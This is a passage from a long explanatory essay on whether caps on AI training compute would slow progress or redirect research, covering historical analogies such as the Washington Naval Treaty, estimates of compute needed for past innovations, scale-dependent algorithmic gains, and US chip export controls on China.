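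Heninger concluded that overhang, a sudden jump after a pause, is uncommon and should not be the default expectation for AI. He suggested this is partly because governments rarely lift a ban completely. When biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA after pausing it in 1974, for example, they had to follow strict guidelines. He also suggested that a ban can put off investors and students, who may not come back. Losing that money and talent would weaken redirection too, since fewer people would be left to look for new algorithms.

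However, he was looking for pauses, not redirection, so his analysis could easily miss redirection. If inventors had responded to a limit by finding a new method so good that progress never slowed, the graph would have shown no pause.

In the discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, one reader also disputed Heninger's use of nuclear power as evidence for his view. Heninger had observed that nuclear advocates hope lighter regulation would return construction costs to their 1960s level, but do not expect them to reach the level the old trend would have produced by now. The reader replied that engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that the industry has mostly not used, so some catching up would be possible. If so, regulation did not stop design work, but the new designs had little effect while hardly anyone could build them. A new AI method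 that needed a large training run would face the same obstacle under a cap.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Another reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which resembles a compute cap more closely because governments limited size directly. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, and limited any new one to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. They also capped each navy's total aircraft carrier tonnage, at 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

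Navies did change what they built. They ordered many cruisers at the 10,000-ton limit, although most existing cruisers were much smaller. The United States and Japan converted unfinished battlecruisers and a battleship into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed. The cruiser race continued until a 1930 treaty limited the total cruiser tonnage of the three largest navies.

It is much harder to show that the treaty brought carrier warfare sooner. Britain already had a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. The carriers of the Second World War depended on much better aircraft, which the treaty did not limit and which several countries were developing for other reasons. The treaty may have helped by freeing hulls and money, but it also restricted carriers.

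The reader who proposed the example calculated that, after the treaty limits ended, the United States built about eight times its pre-war carrier strength by 1945, counting a small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one. Someone else answered that this happened because the country was at war. He argued that with neither the treaties nor the war, the American navy would have had no more than 30 full-sized carriers in 1945. He also doubted that carriers had made battleships as obsolete as the example assumed, since carrier aircraft sank only two battleships at sea.

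Heninger looked into the case after talking to the writer of the blog Naval Gazing. The available figures on total tonnage seemed to show overhang for the American navy and possibly the Italian one, but not for the other great powers, and some of these figures were wrong by a factor of ten. He added that the size of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on the international situation. That seems to explain wartime shipbuilding better than overhang does, so the treaty is good evidence of a change in direction but poor evidence of faster progress.

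According to a short account quoted in a comment in the same discussion, the United States got better performance from ships of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty. Only the American response resembles algorithmic progress under a cap. The other three reflect problems of drafting, inspection and enforcement, which can defeat a limit even if no one invents anything.

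### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An engineer in Lancashire could design a gin for Indian cotton without any American cotton, so the shortage did not take away the tools he needed to adapt. AI researchers need compute for their experiments as well as for the finished system. A limit on chips, such as the one that export controls impose on some countries, therefore also restricts the research needed to find alternatives.

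A cap on individual training runs would let laboratories keep the chips they use for research, so the cotton case is a better guide to that policy. But such a cap would not make compute scarce in general, and Hicks's reasoning gives no grounds to expect laboratories to save it outside their largest runs. They might train many permitted models and combine them. The reader who proposed the naval example expected developers to do something like this during a pause, building systems out of 10 to 100 separate models, each trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

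A commenter on the AI Impacts post raised a related difference. Many technologies may show no overhang because progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's post contains a partial answer. AI developers are among the main buyers of graphics chips, so a pause that cut their orders would probably slow chip improvement too. That answer is weaker for a cap on training runs alone, since laboratories would still want chips for experiments and for serving customers.

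In the cotton, car and naval cases, people also knew of the alternative before the shortage or limit began. Indian cotton was already on sale in Liverpool, and mill owners knew its faults. Engineers had built electric cars, and admirals had seen aircraft carriers. Inventors had to improve something that already worked, if badly. Even the jet engine that revived the land speed record was one that another industry had developed for its own purposes. A more efficient transformer would be a known alternative in this sense, but a new paradigm of the kind Byrnes expects would not.

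## How much compute past AI inventions needed

The more compute it takes to invent a new architecture, the more a compute limit would slow the search for one. A limit would leave most research unaffected if a few chips are enough, but it would slow invention as well as scaling if each new idea needs a data centre.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was a first attempt to measure how much compute past AI inventions needed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is sympathetic to limits on compute, but his main conclusion was that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

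### The catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett started from two models released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They were among the best open models of their time, and their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 innovations that went into them, including those inherited from earlier versions. He left out even famous methods if the developers hadn't used or adapted them. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

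For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of operations and the combined top speed of the chips. He calculated the total by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper, including those trained only for comparison. He needed both estimates because some methods take very few operations to develop but can only be tested on many chips at once.

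The transformer took little compute to invent. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and the experiments in their paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100, a more recent Nvidia chip, could repeat them in a little over a day at 40 percent of its top speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed for a given level of ability 7.2-fold, which is equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

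| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the paper (FLOP) | Hardware, as a number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | New architecture | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides a model's training data structures among chips to save memory | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less traffic to and from chip memory | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide compute between model size and data | 1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
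| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Compresses what attention has to store | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |

ZeRO is one of nine innovations whose development used a negligible number of operations. Eight of the nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check them with a few steps of training. Barnett classes six of the nine as techniques for large-scale training on many chips. Under a cap on large training runs, researchers could still invent such techniques but would have much less use for them.

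### What a cap would have ruled out

Barnett considered caps on the total operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, and caps on the hardware they may own and use. He found that capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Capping hardware at eight H100s would also have ruled out about half.

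Most of the innovations that would have survived date from before 2022. Of the 15 in his table from that period, 12 used less than 10²¹ FLOP, a little below GPT-2's level, compared with six of the 13 from 2022 and 2023 and none of the eight from 2024. Among the architectural changes, the transformer and three later refinements, all from before 2022, each used less than 10²¹ FLOP, while the four from 2022 onward used between 2 × 10²¹ and 1.6 × 10²³.

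Excluding the negligible cases, the number of operations used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, but compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so cheaper chips explain just part of the growth in operations.

If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use 10²⁴ FLOP (leaving out the negligible cases, as before) and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at GPT-2's level would then be several hundred times below the median. Barnett thought that even caps at the projected medians might slow algorithmic progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

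That projection should be treated with some caution because the figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware tended to use more operations, and at least some of them probably ran bigger experiments because they could. If so, a cap would force them to use less compute before it forced them to give up on an idea.

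Both of his caps are also much stricter than the 2023 proposal to pause individual runs above GPT-4's level. The entry in his table that used the most compute, a 2024 method for predicting several tokens at once, took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP across all its experiments. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on each training run would have allowed a single run 260 times larger than that total. If the compute used for such a project grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would not reach 10²⁶ FLOP until about 2030. A cap on the largest runs would therefore barely restrict this kind of research, so one condition of the redirection argument seems fairly likely to hold for now.

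### Which way the errors push

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. They also ran experiments that failed, so each innovation took more compute than he counted, and a cap would have ruled out more of them than he estimated. The effect is limited because the amounts of compute in his table vary so widely. If every innovation had needed ten times the published compute, except those where that amount was negligible, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 14 of the 36 instead of 18.

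Barnett's counts also often leave out the compute used to check that an idea still works in a large model, because he mostly counted the first paper on each innovation and other teams often did that checking later. In his table, the experiments in the 2022 paper on a training method called fill-in-the-middle used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek used a further 8.6 × 10²² on its own test two years later. An idea's value can also be hard to see in small tests. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers first tried multi-query attention, which saves memory, on models too small for memory to be a problem, so its benefit wasn't obvious until models grew.

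Developers in 2026 still struggle to tell early which designs will perform best. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which covers the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model, describes candidate designs that looked equally good on pretraining measures but performed differently in late-stage evaluation. The team called evaluation its tightest bottleneck and wanted a medium-sized test that would use less compute and reliably predict how designs rank after all the later training. Nobody seems to have such a test yet.

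The hardware result is based on less data than the result for operations. Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of those from 2024. Of the 13 without hardware data, 12 used more than 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The gaps are therefore mostly among compute-heavy innovations, and eight H100s would probably have been less adequate than his figure suggests. However, a team can make up for a lack of chips by running the ones it has for longer. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of top speed for a year perform about 10²³ FLOP, and 29 of the 36 innovations used less than that. Some of those 29 still need many chips at once, however long the team is willing to wait.

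Closed laboratories are harder to account for because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish most of their methods. Barnett said only that their compute requirements could be different. They often work at the largest scales, so their innovations may well have taken more compute than the ones in the catalogue. But again, the amount of compute they used is a poor guide to how much was necessary.

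Omitting post-training probably makes caps look more effective than they would be. Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to follow instructions or to reason at length. When Barnett wrote, it generally took much less compute than pretraining, so experiments on it probably needed less compute too. He warned that this might change as developers used more compute for reinforcement learning.

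Barnett expected researchers to adapt to scarce compute by running smaller experiments and dropping unpromising ones sooner, which would weaken a cap's effect. If each innovation had needed only a tenth of its published operation count, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 24 of the 36.

He also called it plausible that strong compute caps could shift work toward innovations that need less compute to develop and are more useful for systems that need less compute to train. This is close to the redirection argument, though he would like compute limits to succeed. His catalogue can't test this idea, because the leading laboratories had plenty of compute throughout the years it covers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explained that he now favours pairing compute limits with some restrictions on research.

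Even with these corrections, half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress, because Barnett gave each innovation the same weight, whether it was the transformer or a slightly better way to split text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the transformer paper but ruled out the Chinchilla experiments as they were run. Both changes also help more at larger scale, so a low cap would have removed much of their benefit even where it permitted the research.

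### New architectures on small budgets

Apart from the transformer itself, nearly everything in the catalogue improves transformers or how developers train them. People who worry about redirection are more interested in attempts to replace the transformer, and researchers have made several such attempts with little compute.

State-space models are the best known. Like the old recurrent networks, they keep a summary of fixed size, so the compute needed for each new token stays constant however long the text is. Earlier versions updated the summary in the same way regardless of the input, and they did poorly on language. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the update depend on the current token, which lets the model keep what is relevant and discard the rest, and introduced a way to compute this quickly on graphics chips. Its model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on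 the paper's tests, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

Gu and Dao, who developed the Mamba architecture, worked at two American universities. By the rule of thumb for standard language models, training their 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model on 300 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is more than GPT-2 took but less than one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

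More than two years later, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Olmo Hybrid* that there was still no consensus on whether the benefits of such designs justified the risk and effort of scaling them up. To provide better evidence, they took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. It was slightly worse at code after pretraining, but scored higher than the original in every main category after a further stage of training. The full run covered up to 6 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule of thumb. So a convincing test of the idea took roughly 50 times the compute estimated for Mamba's largest model.

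By then several large developers had already adopted hybrids. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) as of 22 September 2026. Five of them use recurrent layers, usually about three for every attention layer. All 11 keep some form of attention that can look up individual earlier tokens. But MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built models that mixed recurrent layers with attention, went back to full attention, and then moved to a mix of full and sparse attention.

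This comparison can't show what the closed laboratories use. Among open models, the small-budget proposals have become components of hybrids. A hybrid, like a mixture of experts, is a more efficient version of today's language models and not a new paradigm.

Small recursive models depart further from current practice. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built one with 7 million parameters that drafts an answer and revises it up to 16 times. She tested it on ARC-AGI, two sets of coloured-grid puzzles that require working out a rule from two or three examples. It scored 45 percent on the first set and 8 percent on the second. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model with far more parameters, scored 37 and 5 percent. Training the small model took about three days on four H100s, or at most about 10²¹ FLOP, which either of Barnett's strict caps would have allowed.

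The ARC Prize, a competition based on these puzzles, gave the paper its top award, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But the model was never the best system on these puzzles. Grok 4, another general model, scored 67 and 16 percent in the same comparison, and language models have improved a lot since. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model also only solves puzzles. She trained it separately for each kind, and the design that did best on Sudoku scored zero on mazes even after training on them. Adding layers made the model worse, probably because it had so little data to learn from. The version for ARC-AGI also uses familiar parts, since the network that does the revising is a small stack of transformer blocks, as described in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).

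This result gives some support to the idea that a new paradigm could need little compute, since a tiny model beat far larger ones at a task they found hard. It is weak evidence for general ability, because programs that specialise in one kind of puzzle have often beaten general ones.

### Successes from a world without caps

A catalogue of successful inventions shows how much compute each one needed, but not how likely researchers are to find one. If one in ten ideas that take little compute to test turns out to matter, extra researchers with small compute budgets could speed up progress considerably. If only one in 10,000 does, they might add almost nothing. The same 36 entries could appear in either case, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how large k would be.

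The successful inventions are also known only because somebody scaled them up. The transformer first attracted attention by beating recurrent networks at translation, and researchers learned how much more it could do by training much larger versions. If a strict compute cap had taken effect in 2017, its inventors could still have published the same paper, but the transformer might have remained just a good translation method. A cap near today's frontier, however, would leave plenty of compute for tests on the scale of Olmo Hybrid.

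Small experiments were legal throughout the period, and many academic researchers could afford nothing else. They were therefore free to pursue any route to a new paradigm that needed little compute, but no such route had reached the frontier of open models by September 2026. A cap on large runs could speed up progress on these routes only by freeing people, money or chips. The catalogue also can't rule out a low-compute breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects, because it includes an invention only after a major laboratory has used it.

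## Training experiments on which improvements need scale

Published estimates of how fast better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold a year, a training run at a regulatory compute cap would after seven years match a run about 2,200 times larger that used the methods available when the cap began. At 60-fold a year, this would take less than two years.

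Both figures come from comparing models that developers trained while compute was growing quickly, so they may include gains that depended on that growth. A few groups have therefore trained their own models to find out which methods help a developer with little compute and which need scale.

### What the estimates measure

The 3-fold figure and the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier both come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The statistical model assumes that methods improve each year, so that each parameter and each token of training data contributes more to performance. They estimated that the pretraining compute needed for equal performance fell about threefold a year, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

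Anson Ho later reviewed the field's estimates, including his own, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His estimate had assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which he now called clearly false. One critic had argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower, and Ho conceded that the objection was potentially devastating.

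The 60-fold figure is the higher of two estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both estimates measure catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after the first model reaches it. Scher, who did the analysis, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that each set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell about 60-fold.

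The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and added that developers were more likely to have tuned the newer models to the benchmarks. Scher replied that even the low end was mostly above the 3-fold rate he had previously believed. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

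In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues also looked for models that matched an earlier leading model with less compute. They found that the compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but considered the method "quite unreliable".

The estimates differ partly because Ho's first study covers only pretraining, while Scher's includes gains from post-training. The choice of target also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the rate from the AlexNet test could vary about tenfold between easy and difficult targets.

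Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, also helps developers catch up. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation needs a more capable teacher, so it can spread existing abilities but can't by itself take a capped laboratory beyond them. The 60-fold figure may therefore help predict how soon small groups could match today's best models, but it is a poor guide to how soon a capped laboratory could do something new.

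### One method at two scales

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain accuracy and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The gain is 4. If the gain is still 4 when the old method uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the improvement is scale-invariant. If the new method needs only 10²² FLOP to match the old one at 10²⁴, the gain has grown to 100 and the improvement is scale-dependent. A developer who could never use more than 10²⁰ FLOP would measure only the fourfold gain.

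This can distort estimates based on historical models. Suppose nobody invents anything after the transformer, but everyone trains larger transformers each year. If transformers are a scale-dependent improvement, their lead over older networks grows, and anyone measuring against those networks will report steady algorithmic progress. A cap on scaling would stop all of that progress.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known methods into these two kinds, which they called compute-independent and compute-dependent. They estimated from published results that the transformer had a gain of 20 to 50 and mixture of experts a gain of 7 to 11, and classed both as compute-dependent. None of the compute-independent methods they examined had a gain above 2.

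They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They counted the steps each modified version needed to match the plain version's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). If a modified version never matched it, they used that version's own best loss as the target instead.

| Change to the plain model | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
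|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescales the values inside the model) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three changes above together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

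The paper's headline figure, a combined gain of up to 3.5, comes from the smaller model. In a model about twice as large, the gain was only 1.8, which fits poorly with the label "compute-independent". The two compute-dependent methods went from harmful in the smaller model to roughly neutral in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted. But neither outperformed the plain model, so the experiment did not reach the scale at which such methods are supposed to help. All the runs were also much shorter than full training (about 600,000 steps for the full-size model), which may explain some of the difference between the two sizes.

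Sanderson and colleagues concluded that limits on hardware could slow progress but not stop it, because researchers would keep finding methods that work at any scale. That seems right, but the redirection argument requires that such limits speed up dangerous AI. Their conclusion would hold even if progress continued at half its former speed.

They also expected researchers to concentrate more on compute-independent methods if hardware stopped growing. That would redirect research, though within the existing paradigm. Even in work on those methods, they thought organisations with a lot of compute might have an advantage, since such organisations can run many more small experiments. A cap on individual training runs would leave that advantage in place, while a limit on chips would reduce it.

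### LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they changed one part of a model at a time and measured the effect. Most changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but a small transformer with all the changes had a gain of only 7.9 over an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before transformers. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

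They looked for the missing gains in the effect of scale. They trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers, and fitted a curve to each:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant for each kind of network, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could get below. The larger α is, the faster extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It came out at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers.

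That small difference compounds, so the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. A transformer built from older parts had an α of 0.089, so most refinements since 2017 seem to help about equally at all the sizes tested.

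The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla rule of 2022. It corrected the Kaplan rule of 2020, which had put too much compute into model size and too little into data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas that the benefit of this correction is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰, and a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. They assumed that developers had followed the Kaplan rule, which is unclear for many models.

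They extrapolated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers at that 2023 budget. Multiplying this by the factor of 3.7 and by another 2.6 from scale-invariant changes gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The two scale-dependent changes (the factors of 352 and 3.7) account for about 3.1 of the total's 3.5 factors of ten. That is 88 percent in logarithmic terms, the natural way to divide up gains that multiply.

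A developer with little compute would have gained far less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the decade's algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. Forethought compared two developers between 2017 and 2025, using figures from the first version of the paper, which were higher. A developer whose training compute grew with the field's would have gained 21,400-fold from better methods, while one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained 155-fold, nearly all from the one-time switch to transformers.

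All these totals depend on a long extrapolation. Ho gave the study considerable weight but described its first version as extrapolating "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two values of α were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. A looser way of fixing the curves widens that range to between 17 and 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case, so their share is more trustworthy than the total.

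The LSTM curve is probably the less reliable of the two, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Better settings might close some of the gap. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two later studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, growing with compute. If those studies are right, even more of the progress depended on scale.

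The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale too. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to reach their limits much sooner. But nobody has measured how these gains change with compute, so the suspicion is hard to check.

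### How much comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes to training data either. Their method would not have suited such a test, because it scored models by how well they predicted one kind of text, and those scores are hard to compare between models trained on different text.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. When they changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is well below the 44-fold gain they would have got if the two separate gains multiplied.

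This result conflicts less with the LSTM experiments than it appears to. The oldest recipe tested was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest gain in the other study. Both studies found that later changes to the model itself made training only modestly more efficient at small scale.

Patel and Han warned against concluding that work on models mattered little. They argued that much of it went into making larger training runs possible, by keeping training stable or saving memory, and that an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't capture this benefit. They also suspected that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can learn from almost any data. Most of their data sets were selected from the same web crawl, so progress from data selection may run out.

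Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips. If so, data was the largest contributor here too.

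Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from data, a year before Patel and Han made the same case. But he also saw signs that architecture was starting to matter more, because large laboratories had begun to adopt bigger architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's compressed form of attention.

A cap on large training runs would do little to stop researchers from improving data, because they can test much of that work on small models. Better data would weaken the cap, but it would mostly produce better language models rather than a new paradigm. The cap might also weaken more slowly than usually estimated. If better methods and data made training 1.57 times as efficient each year, after seven years a capped run could match a run about 24 times larger that used the original methods and data. With a threefold gain each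 year, it could match one about 2,200 times larger.

That also makes it harder for redirection to bring dangerous language models sooner. In the earlier example, scaling would produce them in 3.7 years, and better methods alone would take 8.4. If efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year once compute stopped growing, better methods alone would take about 20 years. To beat scaling, researchers would have to double efficiency about five and a half times as often as at that rate. The true rate under a cap is probably higher than 1.57, since Patel and Han left out post-training, but nobody has shown that it is close to what would be needed to beat scaling.

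### Cheap to invent, more valuable at scale

These results are compatible with Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the 36 innovations he studied with less compute than GPT-2 took to train. He measured the compute needed to develop an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much it helped developers with different amounts of compute. They estimated that the transformer, which took little compute to invent, was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute budgets, and that its advantage grew with larger budgets.

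They also argued that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful. Sanderson and colleagues' results for sparse attention show how this could happen. Someone who tried it only on the smaller model would have concluded that it made training about half as efficient.

The argument is plausible, but its two main examples support it unequally. In the paper's tests, modern transformers were almost eight times as efficient as LSTMs at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a few seconds, so a compute cap would not have kept researchers from finding that advantage. This result may depend on the task, since earlier researchers had found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small scales. The Chinchilla rule supports the argument much better, because it offered almost no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the experiments that established it took about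 10²³ FLOP.

But a capped developer would have had little use for the correction. Byrnes observes that researchers corrected the Kaplan rule fairly soon after training runs became large enough for the mistake to matter. If a method's advantage appears only above the cap, the cap may hide it, but no one could legally use that advantage anyway.

Researchers can also test whether an improvement depends on scale without a large run, by training several small models and checking whether the advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues found the steeper curve for transformers this way, in three days on eight older chips. But they already knew roughly what to expect, and such forecasts can be wrong. The Kaplan rule, for example, was extrapolated from a set of models, some of which were too small.

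A shortage of compute may also change which ideas people pursue. A commenter on johnswentworth's post argued that it pushes researchers toward hand-made tweaks with no lasting value, and that most of the inventions of recent years would not have happened without cheaper compute. He offered no measurements, but the small gains from most refinements in the ablations fit his description. If he is right, redirected researchers could do a lot of work and make little progress.

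How much this applies depends on the level of the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, researchers could test an idea at every scale up to roughly that of recent leading models, so they would miss only methods that need even more compute. The gains from known scale-dependent methods would stop growing, but developers would keep the gains they already had. Under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, researchers could miss far more. A limit on chips could also make it hard to repeat a test at several sizes.

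### A new architecture under a cap

Researchers trying to replace the transformer under a compute cap would favour designs that perform best within it, because those are the ones they could use. Such a design might make capped models more capable and easier for small groups to train. If its advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did, the first versions would show only part of what it could do.

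That would matter most when the cap ended. Forethought points out that the same method can have a larger effect if people discover or first use it when more compute is available. If a new design's advantage grew with compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, a sudden hundredfold increase in compute would make that advantage about six times larger, adding to the jump from any hardware overhang.

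It is much less clear whether these results apply to a new paradigm. Compute-equivalent gain compares how much compute two methods need to reach the same result. Gundlach and colleagues note that it may be undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches that result. If a new kind of AI could do something that language models can't do with any amount of compute, an efficiency curve could not describe its advantage.

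The experiments also cover only one replacement of a dominant architecture, and both architectures learned to predict text from large datasets. The transformer got much of its value from scale, so there is some reason to expect that its successor will too. If so, a laboratory under a compute cap might discover the successor but be unable to build a dangerous version of it. That reasoning would not apply to the system Byrnes expects, which would need little compute.

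Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the modest gains since the transformer suggest that, within a paradigm, researchers usually get close to the limit of a working approach quickly. That would fit his expectation of rapid progress after a new paradigm's first success, but he doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence either way.

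## What laboratories did when chips or training were restricted

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories have kept building language models, so their record is the closest thing to a real test of what researchers do when they can't get all the compute they want. It tests only a hardware limit in one country, and some restricted chips still get through. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own training, which provides a second, much shorter test.

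### Four years of chip controls

The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data with each other. American officials thought Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed below one of the thresholds. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that they were wrong because Nvidia already builds electrical fuses into its chips to switch off faulty parts. The company blew fuses on its A100 chip to slow the connections, left the processing power intact, and sold the result in China as the A800. It also sold the H800, a slightly re-engineered version of the H100.

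The government banned both in October 2023. In the year before the ban, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China, although some of those sales were of chips that had little to do with AI.

The restriction on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, also came late. Reports of the plan appeared in July 2024, but the rule did not arrive until December. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Chinese firms probably stockpiled enough memory in those months to keep domestic chip production going for a while. The Trump administration later allowed some exports to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*.

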